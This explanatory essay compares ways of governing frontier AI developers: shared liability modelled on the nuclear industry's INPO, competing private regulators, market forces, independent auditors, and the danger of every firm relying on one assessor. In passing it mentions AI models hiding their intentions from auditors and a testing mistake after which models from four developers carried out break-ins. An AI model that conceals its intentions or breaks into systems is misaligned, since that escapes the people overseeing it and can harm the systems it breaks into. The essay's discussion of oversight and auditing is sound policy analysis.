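After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American nuclear operators realized that another accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of it *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO sends experienced engineers, many from other operators, to inspect and grade each plant, and chief executives learn how their plants compare. The operators' mutual insurer has offered lower premiums to plants with better grades.

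American law also requires every nuclear operator to contribute if an accident causes more harm than one plant's own insurance covers. Each owes up to about $160 million per reactor, which makes a pool of roughly $16 billion. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Benjamin Gil Friedman suggests a similar rule for AI developers. If one could not pay for a catastrophe, the others would have to cover the rest.

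Such arrangements rely on correlated losses. A disaster at one company would hurt its competitors, so they have a reason to correct the careless company before it fails. Under ordinary market selection, they have the opposite incentive because a rival's failure brings them new customers.

Peer pressure had limits even in the nuclear industry. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. Its owner made serious changes only after the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty.

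AI developers would find it harder to set up a body like INPO. In 1979 most American utilities were local monopolies, so an operator lost no business by showing a visiting engineer how its plant worked. A frontier AI developer would be showing its methods to a direct competitor. Some of its rivals are also in other countries, and competition law may make developers wary of agreeing to slow down.

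### Private regulators and auditors

In *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023), the economist Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose making regulators compete instead. Governments would set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. A regulator that found a cheaper way to reach the required level of safety would win business, and one that let developers fall short would lose its licence.

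Letting regulators compete for customers applies Hayek's argument for competition to safety methods, and it could work well for frequent failures. For catastrophes it has the same weakness as market selection. Suppose a lax regulator oversees three developers that each have a 1% yearly chance of a disaster, ten times the permitted level. There is a 74% chance that none has a disaster in ten years. Meanwhile, the lax regulator may attract customers from stricter ones. The government would have to judge regulators by something other than disasters, such as how often they catch faults that officials have planted.

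*AI Governance through Markets* (2025), by Philip Moreira Tomei, Rupal Jain and Matija Franklin, relies on existing forces: insurance, audits, purchasing rules and the checks investors make before investing. The paper argues that standard disclosures about AI risks would help all of these work, because investors and buyers can reward only what they can see. It does not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

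Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the first auditors will start work before those standards are settled.

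Who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others check some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. AI companies could adopt the same rules, although a pollution reading is much easier to check than a judgement about whether a model is hiding its intentions.

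### When every firm relies on the same checker

A single insurer, regulator or auditor can itself cause correlated failure. Before the 2008 financial crisis, three agencies issued nearly all credit ratings, and regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated mortgage securities. When the ratings turned out to be wrong, many banks were in trouble at once. A small example has already occurred in AI, where a testing mistake by Irregular led to break-ins by models from four developers.

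There are still few capable assessors. METR alone assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That made the companies easier to compare, but a danger that METR's methods cannot detect could go unnoticed at all four. Official rules carry a similar risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonized rules on transparency and accountability. Such rules would help most if they left developers free to use different methods.

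The objection is strongest when a common check replaces companies' own precautions. Suppose each developer's safeguards and a common audit independently miss 10% of dangerous faults, so together they miss 1%. If developers relax because they trust the audit, and their own safeguards then miss 30%, the combined figure rises to 3%, still much lower than the 10% they would miss without the audit. It returns to 10% only if they abandon their own safeguards, and then every developer misses the same faults.

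As with safeguards, having several assessors check every developer protects better than giving each developer a different assessor. Suppose four developers' models share a dangerous fault, and each assessor has an independent 20% chance of missing it. With a separate assessor for each developer, there is a 59% chance that at least one developer isn't told about the fault, which could be enough for a catastrophe. If the same two assessors examine all four developers' models, the chance that both miss it is 4%.
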